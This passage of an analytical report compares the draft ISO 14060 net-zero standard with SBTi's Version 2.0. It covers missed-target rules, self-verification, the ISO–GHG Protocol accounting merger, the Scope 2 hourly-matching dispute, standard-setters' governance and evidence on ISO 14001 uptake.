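| 2. Transition plan | "committed to implementing a net zero aligned transition plan" | An inventory, targets, a pathway and a plan | 5 years, with up to 3 more for remedial action |
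| 3. Progress | "on a net zero aligned pathway" | First interim targets and removal milestones met | 5 years, renewable |
| 4. Achievement | "achieved net zero" | Only residual emissions left, balanced by removals | Renewed every year |

The rules on wording address the problem that a company can claim "net zero by 2050" whether it has a detailed plan or only a press release. A company at the second stage must use the words "transition plan" and can't imply that it is already on the pathway. Every claim must also link to the public report behind it.

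Companies that already have a net-zero or carbon-neutral goal can't use the first stage. The furniture maker announced its goal years ago, so it would have to produce a plan before it could mention ISO 14060. This rule prevents a company from replacing an existing goal with a commitment to set one later. The company could still repeat its old slogan without referring to ISO.

A company can cite the ISO standard for years before it shows progress. In ISO's example, a company makes its first claim in 2027, publishes its plan in 2029, needs two extra years to meet its first target and claims progress in 2036. For those nine years its claims are based on its intentions, although it has to report its emissions every year from the second stage on and explain any significant deviation within 30 months.

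A company that no longer meets the conditions must withdraw the claim from all its communications. ISO does not approve claims, so it cannot revoke them. Unless the company has hired a certifier, it decides for itself when to withdraw the claim, until a regulator or competitor takes it to court.

### After a missed target

Under clause 16.6, a company that misses an interim target can keep or regain its claim if it meets three conditions. It must have reduced its emissions in each scope since the last target date, and carried out its transition plan except where events beyond its control made that impossible. It must also finance other climate projects to address the excess emissions.

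The consequences of missing a target depend on the size of the miss. A company enters an "adjustment period" if it can still stay within its overall Scope 1 budget and its Scope 2 or 3 emissions are no more than 25% above target. It keeps its claim but must state publicly that it missed the target and by how much. If the overshoot is larger, or the company can no longer stay within its Scope 1 budget, it loses the claim and enters a "remedial period". It then has 12 months to produce a binding plan, with evidence that it has secured the funding. Either period can last at most three years. A company can have only two periods in total, and they can't be consecutive, so missing two targets in a row ends the claim.

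These limits are more precise than anything SBTi has published so far on missed targets, but the 25% limit is much more generous than it sounds. ISO measures the overshoot against the company's target emissions, not against the cut it promised. In the draft's example, a company has Scope 3 emissions of 150 million tonnes, promises to reduce them to 120 million and ends up at 142 million. That is 18% above the target, so the company keeps its claim, although it has made 8 million of the 30 million tonnes of cuts it promised, or 27%.

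The tolerance of 25% above the 120 million tonne target allows emissions of up to 150 million tonnes, the company's starting level. At 149 million tonnes, the company would have delivered one-thirtieth of the promised cut and still been eligible. The same flaw affects any first target that requires a cut of 20% or less, because the tolerance is at least as large as the cut. The working group could correct this before publication by basing the threshold on the promised reduction.

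The payment for excess emissions also covers only the target year. Suppose the company in the example was meant to cut its emissions in equal steps over five years, and each year's cut fell short by the same amount. Its excess emissions would grow from 4.4 million tonnes in the first year to 22 million in the fifth. The total would be 66 million tonnes, but the company would have to address only the 22 million from the fifth year. It could do this by financing projects with an estimated effect of that size, or by charging itself a fee per tonne and giving its own justification for the rate.

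Other conditions may prevent the worst abuses. A company that did nothing would have trouble proving that it had carried out its plan, and few companies will want to announce a missed target. For Scope 1, the budget remains a limit regardless of any percentage. But judging whether a late starter can cut 9 kt a year instead of 3 requires a prediction, which will depend on who examines the plan.

### Who checks

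Clause 15 of ISO 14060 requires companies to have their claims validated or verified, but lets them choose a first-, second- or third-party check. Reports that the standard will require independent verification are therefore wrong. They probably go back to the launch, when both ISO and BSI called the standard "independently verifiable". That term means only that an outsider can check a company against the standard, which was not possible with IWA 42.

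The furniture maker's sustainability manager could write the transition plan and a colleague in internal audit could validate it. The company would meet the clause as long as the colleague followed ISO 14064-3, the standard for checking greenhouse gas statements, or a comparable standard, and recorded the methods. ISO suggests wording that companies can use to state that they validated a claim internally. The claim must include information about how the check was done, so a careful reader can tell an internal review from an accredited one.

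The reason is ISO's neutrality principle, which holds that a manufacturer, a buyer and an independent laboratory should all be able to use the same text. This works well for a steel bolt, because a buyer who doubts the manufacturer's test can repeat it on a machine. The principle fits net-zero claims badly, since most of the data belong to the company and a buyer who doubts the furniture maker's plan for 2045 has no comparable test to run.

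The principle does have advantages here. Accredited verifiers are expensive for small companies and scarce in some countries. The principle also prevents a serious conflict of interest, because BSI both leads the drafting and sells net-zero certification. Under a third-party rule, BSI would have helped write a standard that forced companies to buy a service it offers.

The draft has stricter verification rules for carbon removals than for the companies that buy them. Under clause 12.4, an accredited body must verify a removal before anyone issues a credit for it, and a competent party must independently verify the measurements and methods. The furniture maker would need independently verified removals for its last 20,000 tonnes, but could check for itself whether it had cut the other 180,000.

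Governments and customers can close this gap by requiring third-party verification. A hotel chain, for example, can write it into its contracts with suppliers. The EU already requires it for promises to consumers about future environmental performance, so the furniture maker's internal audit would not be enough for an advertisement in Germany, though it would satisfy ISO 14060 in a country without such a law.

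## The ISO and Greenhouse Gas Protocol partnership

ISO wrote its own net-zero texts, IWA 42 and ISO 14060, alongside the private criteria. For the underlying accounting rules, which determine how many tonnes a company reports, ISO is instead merging its standard with those of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), a private body whose standards are the most widely used.

### Private rules that became law

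The World Resources Institute (WRI) and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), an association of large companies, launched GHG Protocol in 1998 and still convene it. WRI also co-founded SBTi. GHG Protocol's Corporate Standard was first published in 2001, and the second edition, from 2004, still applies. It specifies which subsidiaries and joint ventures a company should include in its inventory and divides emissions into the three scopes. The Scope 3 Standard (2011) sorts value-chain emissions into 15 categories, and the Scope 2 Guidance (2015) covers purchased electricity, steam, heat and cooling. ISO published its own standard for company inventories, ISO 14064-1, in 2006.

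GHG Protocol's standards, which no country voted on, spread because other bodies built on them, as described in its *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026). One is CDP, through which over 22,000 companies disclosed environmental data in 2025. SBTi requires an inventory that follows all three documents. IFRS S2, the climate disclosure standard of the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), requires companies to measure emissions under the Corporate Standard, and over 40 jurisdictions are adopting IFRS S2 or have proposed to. The EU's looser reporting rules call for companies to consider GHG Protocol's requirements.

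The UN High-Level Expert Group had pictured ISO and the ISSB working together to turn private norms into ground rules that governments could enforce. In carbon accounting, the ISSB and governments did this without ISO.

Within GHG Protocol, a Steering Committee decides when a standard needs revising and ratifies the final text. An Independent Standards Board decides the content, and technical working groups of outside experts help develop it. The co-hosts, WRI and WBCSD, own the rulebook, GHG Protocol's *Standard Development and Revision Procedure* (2024). These bodies choose between options by applying the criteria of integrity, impact on climate action, and feasibility, in that order, so in principle they prefer a more accurate rule to an easier one.

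### The terms of the merger

On 9 September 2025, GHG Protocol and ISO announced that they would combine their standards under both names (GHG Protocol, 2025). The agreement covers emissions accounting for companies, products and projects. A joint working group is writing the product standard, while GHG Protocol leads on the corporate one. In July 2026, the two bodies settled on a single corporate standard that will merge ISO 14064-1 with the Corporate Standard, the Scope 2 Guidance, the Scope 3 Standard and new rules on "actions and market instruments", such as certificates for low-carbon steel. GHG Protocol's standard on land use and removals stays outside the merger for now.

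The procedures of the two bodies fit together like this:

| Step | GHG Protocol | ISO |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Working groups develop the text and the standards board decides | Experts from ISO's working group joined the groups in early 2026, and ISO attends board meetings without a vote |
| Consultation (second quarter of 2027) | Anyone can comment | National bodies comment on the same text as a committee draft |
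| Approval | The board approves and the Steering Committee ratifies | National bodies vote on the text the board has approved |
| Publication (fourth quarter of 2028) | Both logos | Both logos |

In an ordinary ISO project, comments on a committee draft go back to the ISO committee. In the joint project, GHG Protocol's working groups consider them alongside all other comments, and GHG Protocol's board decides. Countries still vote at the end under ISO's usual rules, which require two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes against, but by then they can mostly only accept or reject the text.

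GHG Protocol stresses that each organization makes its own final decision on adoption. If countries rejected the draft, GHG Protocol could still publish it alone. A vote in favour with requests for technical changes would be more awkward. There would be two standards again if only ISO made the changes, so the board would have to accept them too.

Each body may also decide for itself how to distribute the text. GHG Protocol plans to keep its standards free for non-commercial use, while ISO usually charges, so the same document could be free on one website and for sale on another. In its published answers about the partnership, GHG Protocol doesn't name the copyright holder. If the partners later split over a revision, the copyright holder could stop the other from using the joint text.

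The partnership has already delayed GHG Protocol's work. GHG Protocol had aimed to finish its revision by 2027, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *GHG Protocol Announces ISO Partnership to Develop Unified Carbon Accounting Standards*. It then postponed its draft of the Corporate Standard to wait for the joint one, Trellis reported. GHG Protocol attributes the later dates mainly to ISO's procedures. If it decides to run a pilot test, that would push the dates back further.

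### One factory, four figures

The hardest question in the new standard is how to count emissions from purchased electricity, known as Scope 2. Companies currently report two Scope 2 figures. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid, and the market-based figure uses the emissions from the electricity the company has contracted to buy.

Suppose the furniture maker's 15,000 tonnes of Scope 2 emissions come from using 37,500 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh. Its location-based figure is 15,000 tonnes, whatever contracts it signs. If it buys certificates for 37,500 MWh from a solar farm, its market-based figure is zero. Under the 2015 guidance, certificates need only match consumption "as close as possible" in time, and companies can match them over a whole year.

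But the factory also runs at night, when it uses 15,000 MWh and the solar farm produces nothing. In 2025, GHG Protocol proposed that large organizations match certificates to consumption hour by hour. The furniture maker would have no certificates for the night shift, so it would have to calculate the emissions from those 15,000 MWh using the *residual mix*, the electricity nobody has claimed. This mix is usually dirtier than the grid average because other buyers have claimed the clean power. The proposal also included a deliverability rule, which would require that the solar farm could plausibly supply the factory's location.

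With an invented residual mix of 0.5 tonnes per MWh, and assuming that the solar farm covers the factory's needs in every daylight hour, the figures are:

| Method | Calculation | Tonnes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 37,500 × 0.4 | 15,000 |
| Market-based, matched over the year | Certificates cover everything | 0 |
| Market-based, matched by the hour | 15,000 × 0.5 | 7,500 |
| Market-based, solar farm on a grid that can't reach the factory | 37,500 × 0.5 | 18,750 |

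If no residual mix existed for the area, the company would have to assume fossil power for the night shift. At 0.8 tonnes per MWh, it would report 12,000 tonnes instead of 7,500.

The factory uses the same electricity in every row. None of the four figures shows whether the company's money led anyone to build a solar farm, which is what much of the dispute is about.

### The dispute over hourly matching

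About 45 experts developed the proposal over two years. In July 2025, two months before the ISO partnership, the standards board voted 10 to 1 to send the market-based part to public consultation, according to GHG Protocol's *Summary of ISB Meeting* (2026). To make this part easier to apply, GHG Protocol proposed exempting most organizations from hourly matching, letting companies without hourly data use standard load profiles, and considering protection for existing long-term contracts.

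Large electricity buyers, including Apple, Amazon and Schneider Electric, objected anyway, warning GHG Protocol that tougher rules would slow the corporate energy transition. But buyers differed. In 2020, Google had set a goal of running on carbon-free electricity every hour by 2030.

The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses. Of the 909 respondents who rated hourly matching, 22% supported it and 70% gave it one of the two lowest scores, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026):

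| Respondents | Number | Support | Little or no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 82% |
| Energy suppliers and utilities | 81 | 26% | 62% |
| NGOs | 71 | 49% | 45% |
| Academia | 31 | 48% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 19% |

These percentages don't measure expert opinion. Anyone could respond, and almost half of the ratings came from companies, many of which would have to do the extra work or pay more for electricity contracts. The data providers also have an interest, because hourly accounting would create demand for their products.

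Among opponents, 87% feared that the rule would discourage companies from buying clean power voluntarily, and 86% cited the administrative burden. They argued that companies might replace long-term contracts, which help finance new plants, with certificates sold separately from the electricity. Fewer, 71%, doubted that hourly matching would make inventories meaningfully more accurate. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026), an American association of governance professionals, also urged GHG Protocol not to undermine established ways of buying renewable electricity. The FRC, the UK's accounting regulator, found general support for the aims among the people it consulted, but also concerns about complexity, data and cost.

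Among supporters, 96% thought hourly matching would better reflect how grids work and stop companies from claiming to use solar power at night. Some cited modelling by Princeton, TU Berlin and the International Energy Agency, which suggests that hourly matching makes purchases more likely to lower a grid's emissions. It could do this by raising the value of batteries and of plants that run when wind and sun are scarce.

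But a few critics pointed out that this research combines hourly matching and deliverability with a third condition, that the electricity comes from new plants, which GHG Protocol left out. The furniture maker could match every hour with power from a 40-year-old dam and report zero. This is a strong objection to presenting the rule as a way to cut emissions, but a much weaker one to the argument for accuracy, since a company can't use solar power from noon at midnight, whether the solar farm is old or new.

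In July 2026 the board changed direction and asked for further work on several market-based approaches that would reflect different "theories of change" (GHG Protocol, *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary*, 2026). The furniture maker might then report zero under one approach and 7,500 tonnes under another. GHG Protocol has not decided whether companies would choose one approach or report under all of them. Readers would learn more than they do now if companies had to publish every figure, but if companies could choose, most would presumably pick the lowest.

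Either way, GHG Protocol leaves it to regulators and target-setting programmes such as SBTi to decide which figures they accept.

### Whose process prevails

So far, GHG Protocol's own process has shaped the Scope 2 proposal. Its working group wrote the proposal before the partnership existed, and its board changed course after GHG Protocol's own consultation. ISO's representative attended the board's meeting on 14 July 2026 as an observer, according to GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026). The working group takes up comments from ISO's experts only in the second half of 2026, alongside the public comments.

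The ISO vote could still limit what the board can adopt. GHG Protocol ranks integrity above feasibility, so its board may approve a rule that most companies dislike. But opposition from 82% of responding companies would be hard to reconcile with ISO's definition of consensus.

ISO gives each country one vote, whereas Europe and North America supplied 70% of the responses to the consultation and sub-Saharan Africa supplied only seven responses. If all 73 participating members of the ISO committee voted and nobody else did, 19 negative votes would defeat the draft. Opponents of hourly matching named Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, China and Japan among the countries that lack the necessary meters, registries or certificates. A strict global rule would therefore probably need regional exemptions to pass, and some respondents have already suggested them.

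### What each side gains and gives up

GHG Protocol gains a text that national standards bodies can adopt, along with ISO's standing with governments, some of which already use ISO's greenhouse gas standards in legislation. ISO gives up control of the drafting but gains a text that CDP, SBTi and the ISSB's users already rely on, which it could hardly have achieved by revising ISO 14064-1 alone. Companies that now prepare two inventories for different customers or regulators should eventually need only one.

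The new standard won't automatically become law in places where the old one is law. IFRS S2 cites the 2004 version of the Corporate Standard, so the ISSB would have to amend IFRS S2 before companies reporting under it had to switch. KPMG advises companies to keep using the current standards and watch for announcements about the new one from the ISSB, the European Commission and other regulators.

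GHG Protocol may also have to give up a stricter rule on verification. Its Corporate Standard working group will consider whether to require companies to have their inventories verified, which the 2004 edition doesn't do. A joint standard with ISO could require verification, but under ISO's neutrality principle it would have to leave the choice of verifier to companies, laws and programmes such as SBTi.

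## Formal and private standard-setting compared on legitimacy, rigour and uptake

Suppose the furniture maker has a German parent, which puts it in SBTi's Category A, and its managers are choosing between Version 2.0 and the ISO draft. They could use both, but each takes work, so they start by comparing them:

| | SBTi Version 2.0 | Draft ISO 14060 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rule | SBTi, with advice from expert groups; its Technical Council approved the text and its trustees adopted it | Experts appointed by national standards bodies and liaison organizations; the national bodies vote |
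| Who checks | A third party checks the data, and a validation body assesses targets and later progress | Anyone the company chooses, including its own staff |
| What it may claim first | That its near-term targets are validated | That it is "committed to implementing a net zero aligned transition plan" |
| What follows a missed target | It can stay if it shows best efforts, and its next target is steeper; SBTi has not published the minimum progress required | It keeps the claim for up to three years if the miss is within set limits; otherwise it loses the claim and has 12 months to produce a funded plan |
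| What it costs | About £13,000 to £17,000 for validation at 2025 prices, plus the outside check of its data | 67 Swiss francs for the draft, then staff time or a verifier's fee |
| Who hears a complaint | SBTi Services about a validation, SBTi about the standard | ISO or a national body about the standard; the verifier, if there is one, or a regulator or court about the company's claim |

The cost row covers only fees. Actually cutting emissions will cost far more under either standard.

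A standard is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it even when they dislike the result. That depends on who could help write it, who could block it, whether outsiders can see who did what, and where objectors can appeal. Rigour depends on how much the standard demands and how likely a company that falls short is to be caught. The number of users is a poor measure of uptake unless we also know how much they emit and whether they behave differently after adopting the standard.

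The emissions cut under a standard depends on its rigour multiplied by its uptake and by the share of the required cut that companies deliver. If companies emitting 100 million tonnes adopt a standard that requires a 40% cut, and they deliver three-quarters of it, emissions fall by 30 million tonnes. If a stricter standard requires a 50% cut but attracts companies with half the emissions, and they deliver half the required cut, emissions fall by 12.5 million tonnes. Some of either cut would have happened anyway. Legitimacy matters indirectly, because it affects who adopts a standard and whether a government is willing to write it into law.

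### What the Oxford reviewers found

*Governing Climate Credibility* (McGivern, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reviews five standard-setters: ISO, SBTi, GHG Protocol, the ISSB and the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which writes standards for sustainability reports. It examines their governance and accountability, independence, strategy and purpose, and process and technical rigour. It does not rank the five or judge the content of their standards. The IKEA Foundation paid for the review and has been one of SBTi's main donors, but the reviewers criticize SBTi at least as much as ISO.

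The people who run ISO have little say over what its standards contain. A separate Technical Management Board oversees procedure, and no individual sits on both that board and the ISO Council, though the same national body may have a seat on each. About 4,500 standards are in development at once, so the Council could hardly steer the content of any one of them. McGivern and colleagues conclude that the substance depends far more on the experts involved and the committee's secretariat. ISO lists Canada's standards body as the secretariat for ISO 14060.

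It is therefore awkward that ISO, alone among the five, doesn't publish its experts' names. ISO told the reviewers that experts contribute to a national position, so naming them would exaggerate their personal weight, and that listing some 60,000 people would be a lot of work. The reviewers answer that the drafting group's composition still matters despite later consultation, because the first draft frames what everyone else comments on. They suggest that ISO at least publish the organizations, sectors and types of stakeholder in each group. This would meet ISO's first objection, since it names nobody, and would take very little effort for a single working group.

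ISO has well-developed rules on conflicts of interest. Its public code of ethics applies to technical committees, which hear its provisions at the start of every meeting. A policy from 2025 sets out what a member with a conflict must do, from abstaining to taking part under restrictions. The Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's *Governing climate credibility* (2026), a summary of the review, lists this policy among its examples of leading practice. But an outsider who doesn't know who is taking part can't tell whether anyone has followed the policy.

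ISO gets its money from selling standards and from members' subscriptions, which rise with national income and trade, so no donor could threaten to withdraw from a standard it disliked. But rich countries have an advantage in running the organization, because the six largest contributors get automatic seats on the 21-member Council.

SBTi lets outsiders see much more of the drafting. It publishes its experts' names and terms of reference, and the minutes of the Technical Council and the purely advisory expert groups. If the furniture maker objected to the rule on steel certificates, it could look up who had discussed the rule.

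SBTi's weakness is in the governance of its board. It has no separate body to oversee procedure, so its nine trustees do this themselves, and no structured process exists for reviewing the trustees' performance. McGivern and colleagues call this a significant gap in accountability. The problem has already occurred in practice, since the trustees bypassed the procedure in April 2024. SBTi also has rules for balancing interests among its experts but not on its board, where its founding partners hold permanent seats.

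SBTi's chief executive may attend the Technical Council only as an observer and may speak only when invited. The reviewers worry less about interference in a single decision than about strategy. Management had presented the new standard as more "pragmatic", and the reviewers question how far this framing shaped the setting in which the experts then worked.

Philanthropy provided 72.8% of SBTi's income in 2024. SBTi's staff say most has come from validation fees since 2025, though the audited accounts were not yet available to confirm this. The change shifts influence from donors to the companies that pay for validation. Losing one company would barely affect SBTi's income, but SBTi has a financial reason to hesitate over a stricter rule that would drive away a fifth of them.

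SBTi handles complaints better than ISO. Its procedure is easy to find, and a new Standards Oversight Committee, which includes outside experts, hears appeals about technical decisions. The published policy doesn't make clear whether the committee can overturn those decisions. ISO accepts complaints about how it developed a standard, but the reviewers found no obvious address for them. ISO doesn't consider anonymous complaints, and an expert with a grievance normally has to go through the national body that appointed them.

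ISO's secrecy about who sits on working groups has caused trouble in its partnership with GHG Protocol, which names the members of its own groups but can't name those of the joint ones. Danny Cullenward, who resigned from GHG Protocol's Independent Standards Board in June 2026, complained among other things that the joint groups' confidential membership was "heavily tilted in favor of industry interests". Outsiders can't check this, but ISO could settle the question by publishing the list.

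### Who has the time to take part

Older research gives some reason to take Cullenward's complaint seriously. In *Who Develops ISO Standards?* (2004), Morikawa and Morrison of the Pacific Institute, an American research organization, found that industry and rich countries dominated ISO's committees, while consumer groups, environmental groups and poorer countries were thinly represented. Their survey is more than 20 years old and doesn't cover the net-zero working group, but the main cause of the imbalance remains, since ISO doesn't pay its experts and their employers or national bodies bear the cost.

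The working group on ISO 14060 met for 41 days over two years, not counting travel or time spent reading drafts. A steel company can lend an engineer for that long because the result may affect its sales, but a consumer group in Nairobi has less to gain and fewer people to send. ISO runs an action plan to support developing countries and reserves donations for such work, but McGivern and colleagues found little evidence of practical measures, such as paying participants' costs, at most of the five bodies.

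Giving each country one vote doesn't equalize influence over ISO standards, because much of that influence is exercised before the vote. Büthe and Mattli made this argument in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), drawing on surveys of companies in the United States and Europe. European countries generally have one national body that collects domestic views and presents them early and consistently. The United States has many competing standards organizations, so American companies often learned of proposals later and had less success changing them. A country's influence depended less on the size of its economy than on whether its institutions matched ISO's.

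ISO can choose to require balanced participation. For ISO 26000, its 2010 guidance on social responsibility, each country could nominate up to six experts, one each from industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organizations, and a category for research and support services. Brazil and Sweden led the work together. Organizations cannot be certified against the resulting guidance. One case can't show whether the wider participation caused this, but IWA 42, which was open to anyone, also produced guidance that can't be used for certification.

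Private bodies, like ISO, have difficulty finding people who can spare months to work on a standard. But ISO has a representative with a formal vote in nearly every country, and a government that dislikes a draft can work through that representative. SBTi offers governments nothing comparable. Its advantage is that a journalist or a competitor can examine how it reached a decision. A sceptical customer would probably care more about SBTi's minutes than ISO's ballot, though the ballot would probably matter more to a regulator deciding which text to copy.

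### What trade law adds

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade favours international standards in two ways. A government that writes a binding technical rule for products must base it on the relevant international standard, if one exists, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the rule's purpose. If the rule follows the standard and serves a recognized aim such as protecting the environment, the WTO presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Another country can still challenge the rule, but must overcome that presumption.

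Suppose a government required a climate label on all furniture and based its criteria on a private scheme. If Vietnam complained that its exporters could not comply, the government would have to defend the criteria without the presumption. Criteria based on an ISO standard would be easier to defend.

A private body such as SBTi, which has no member countries, can't easily get its criteria recognised as an international standard under WTO rules. In a 2012 dispute over dolphin-safe tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat an agreement among several countries as an international standard because other countries could join only by invitation.

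The benefit to ISO 14060 is smaller than it first appears, though, because the agreement covers products and the methods of making them, while the draft covers organizations and excludes their products. A law on the furniture maker's claims about itself as a company might not fall under the agreement. ISO 14068-1 does cover products, so an exporting country could argue that the EU should have used that standard as the basis for its rules on neutrality claims. The EU would presumably reply that a standard allowing offset-based claims can't serve a law meant to stop them. Enforcement is also weak. The Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear cases since 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved.

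Private rules do not need this status to become law either. McGivern and colleagues report that more than 80 jurisdictions use or refer to GRI's standards in policy or regulation, and GHG Protocol's accounting rules reached company law through the ISSB. ISO reminds reviewers on the cover of the ISO 14060 draft that national regulations may one day refer to the text. That is a real prospect, but a regulator could refer to SBTi's text just as freely when regulating companies rather than goods.

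### Whether countries water down the rules

A common argument against formal standards is that a text has to satisfy the least willing countries, so it ends up weak. If so, ISO 14060 should be looser than Version 2.0 nearly everywhere. It isn't:

| Point | SBTi Version 2.0 | Draft ISO 14060 | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term Scope 3 target | Optional | Required, covering all of Scope 3 | ISO |
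| Scope 1 after a slow start | Steeper cuts, but no need to make up the excess | A limit on total emissions up to the net-zero year | ISO |
| Certificates for low-carbon goods | Can count towards near-term targets | Cannot replace the cuts in the plan | ISO |
| Smaller companies | No Scope 3 target in Category B | Same requirements as for multinationals | ISO |
| Latest end date for Scope 1 | 2050 | The country's own date if that is later | SBTi |
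| Scope 3 in interim targets | Every category above 5%, with listed exceptions | Sources above thresholds the company sets | SBTi |
| Who checks | Independent bodies | The company chooses | SBTi |

For the furniture maker, which standard covers more emissions depends on the clause. Under SBTi, its near-term targets must cover all 25,000 tonnes of Scopes 1 and 2, plus materials, transport and disposal in Scope 3. These add up to 190,000 of its 200,000 tonnes, or less if disposal is among the permitted exceptions. Under the ISO draft, if the company sets its magnitude threshold at 10%, it can leave out disposal and commuting but may have to include business travel, which would bring the total to 179,000 tonnes. SBTi covers slightly more in the first five years, but in the long term ISO requires a target for all 175,000 tonnes of Scope 3, while SBTi requires no Scope 3 target.

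The ISO draft is lenient where countries' interests differ most. Later end dates suit India and other countries with later national targets, and letting companies choose their thresholds avoids an argument about what counts as large. The self-check would be there regardless of these differences, because it follows from ISO's neutrality principle. The argument about consensus therefore holds for some clauses but not for the Scope 1 budget, which survived two years of negotiation.

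One explanation is that both bodies face pressure to weaken their rules, ISO from the national delegates whose votes it needs and SBTi from the companies it needs to come back. SBTi weakened several requirements after thousands of companies had tried to meet them. Nobody has yet tried to keep within ISO's carbon budget, and national delegates could agree to it easily because doing so did not commit any company in their country. If a few hundred companies adopt the standard and exceed their budgets in the early 2030s, they will complain to their national committees, and ISO may weaken the clause in the second edition.

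The comparison also somewhat favours ISO because its text is still a draft and could be relaxed. SBTi later relaxed some of the requirements in its own drafts, such as the deadline for transition plans. ISO's working group still has to address the comments from the 2026 ballot, which are likely to include objections to strict clauses.

### A strict text and a strict check

According to *ISO consults on draft international net zero standard*, which the law firm Linklaters wrote for its clients, a business that exceeds the permitted threshold will have to withdraw its claim. But someone must first determine that the business has exceeded it, and that person can be one of its own employees.

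Suppose the furniture maker's Scope 3 target for 2032 is 140,000 tonnes and its actual emissions are 178,000. The limit is 25% above the target, or 175,000, so the company should lose its claim. Its figure for steel depends on an estimate of emissions per tonne. If the sustainability team switches to a database with slightly lower values and the total falls to 174,000, the company keeps the claim. The change may be defensible, but an internal auditor who reports to the same managing director is unlikely to ask why the team switched databases that year.

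An outside auditor is better placed to question claims, but formal independence may not be enough. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Industrial plants already had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

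The legal limits were the same for both groups of plants, so the difference came from how the plants were audited. Pollution from a chimney is easier to remeasure than a supply chain's emissions, and the plants faced a regulator, which no voluntary standard provides. Still, the result counts against assuming that third-party checks are reliable. Under SBTi's standard, the company pays for the outside check of its data, as the Gujarat plants did. ISO's standard makes outside verification optional, and a company that chooses it also pays the verifier. SBTi is stricter on checking, but neither body has adopted the arrangement that worked in Gujarat, where someone else picked and paid the auditor.

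### What ISO 14001 shows about uptake

SBTi has validated targets for more than 11,000 companies. ISO 14060 has not yet been published and has no users. *ISO 14060*, a guide from the consultancy Verco, gives an expected publication date of around May 2027. People who argue that ISO could catch up usually cite ISO 14001, its standard for environmental management systems.

A company certified to ISO 14001, first published in 1996, must have an environmental policy, set objectives, assign responsibilities, commit to obeying the law and review its progress. The standard doesn't set limits on how much the company may pollute. ISO counted 529,853 valid certificates at the end of 2022. The count fell to about 300,000 the following year, mainly because many certificates in China went unreported. These figures also don't show how many companies are certified, since one company can hold several certificates.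 Statistics for even the best-known formal standard are therefore less reliable than those for SBTi, which validates every target itself and can count them.

Whether certification changes anything is disputed. The most favourable results come from the United States, where *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared certified and uncertified facilities among more than 3,000 major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more, even after the study allowed for differences in past emissions, past compliance and likelihood of seeking certification.

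Other studies found that certification had little or no effect. Philippe Barla's 2007 analysis used monthly data from 37 pulp and paper plants in Quebec between 1997 and 2003. After certification, plants showed no significant change in suspended solids or waste water volume, and the results for a third measure of water pollution varied from plant to plant. Allen Blackman's *Does Eco-certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?* (2012) used data on more than 80,000 Mexican facilities to compare certified plants with similar uncertified ones. Plants that regulators had recently fined were more likely to seek certification, but certification had no large or lasting effect on whether they obeyed the law.

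The Mexican result is consistent with companies seeking certificates so they have something to show inspectors. In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001: A Rational Myth?* (2007), Olivier Boiral described similar behaviour inside nine certified industrial organizations in Canada. Much of the management system existed to satisfy auditors, and employees often paid little attention to it between audits. Nine organizations were too few to estimate how common this is. In a later review of more than 90 studies, Boiral and colleagues found that most reported benefits, but many relied on managers' own opinions of how well their systems worked.

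The studies disagree partly because they measure different things in different places. American facilities faced active regulators and customers who cared about the certificate, and both gave companies a reason to do what their manuals described. It may be that certification can help when outsiders are already watching a company, but does little when the company only wants the certificate.

None of this supports a forecast that ISO 14060 will have half a million users. ISO has published more than 26,000 standards, and researchers study ISO 14001 because it became popular, so its uptake is a poor guide to how widely a new standard will be used. ISO 14001 also had help that the net-zero draft lacks. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to become certified, and many companies already employed certifiers for ISO 9001, the quality standard, who could add an environmental audit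 to the same visit.

ISO 14060 also requires more than ISO 14001. A furniture factory can meet ISO 14001 with procedures and modest objectives. Under ISO 14060 it would have to stay within a carbon budget and eventually get its suppliers' emissions close to zero, which may cost millions. Fewer companies could adopt ISO 14060 for that reason, but each adoption could matter more. Adoptions will also be harder to count, because a company that checks its own claim needs no certificate and may not appear in any statistics.

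ISO 14060 could also reach organizations that SBTi doesn't, such as universities and oil producers. If an oil company used it while opening new fields, uptake would rise but the standard's reputation would probably suffer.

### Rivals or partners

ISO describes the work as divided between its standard and SBTi's. Noelia Garcia Nebra, ISO's head of sustainability, told ESG Dive that the draft supports organizations in developing their own transition plans "based on where they are". Under this division, a company could take its targets from SBTi and use ISO's standard for the plan and the claim. Trellis' *ISO's new net zero standard is here* reports that the draft refers to other widely accepted methods, including SBTi's new standard.

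SBTi also avoids describing other standard-setters as competitors. Kristin Komives of SBTi, quoted by the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment, responded to the Oxford review by welcoming the chance to learn from other climate standard-setters and share lessons with them. Garcia Nebra responded similarly. McGivern and colleagues note that all five organizations take part in one another's revisions.

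These statements appear sincere, but the two organizations also need each other's goodwill, which gives them a reason to make such statements. The texts overlap too much to separate cleanly, and they disagree on important details. If the furniture maker buys certificates from a low-carbon steel mill, it may be on track under SBTi and behind under ISO in the same year. To satisfy both, it has to follow the stricter rule on each point: SBTi's 5% threshold and outside checks, and ISO's carbon budget and long-term Scope 3 target. A plan that did so would be excellent, but few companies will adopt one voluntarily.

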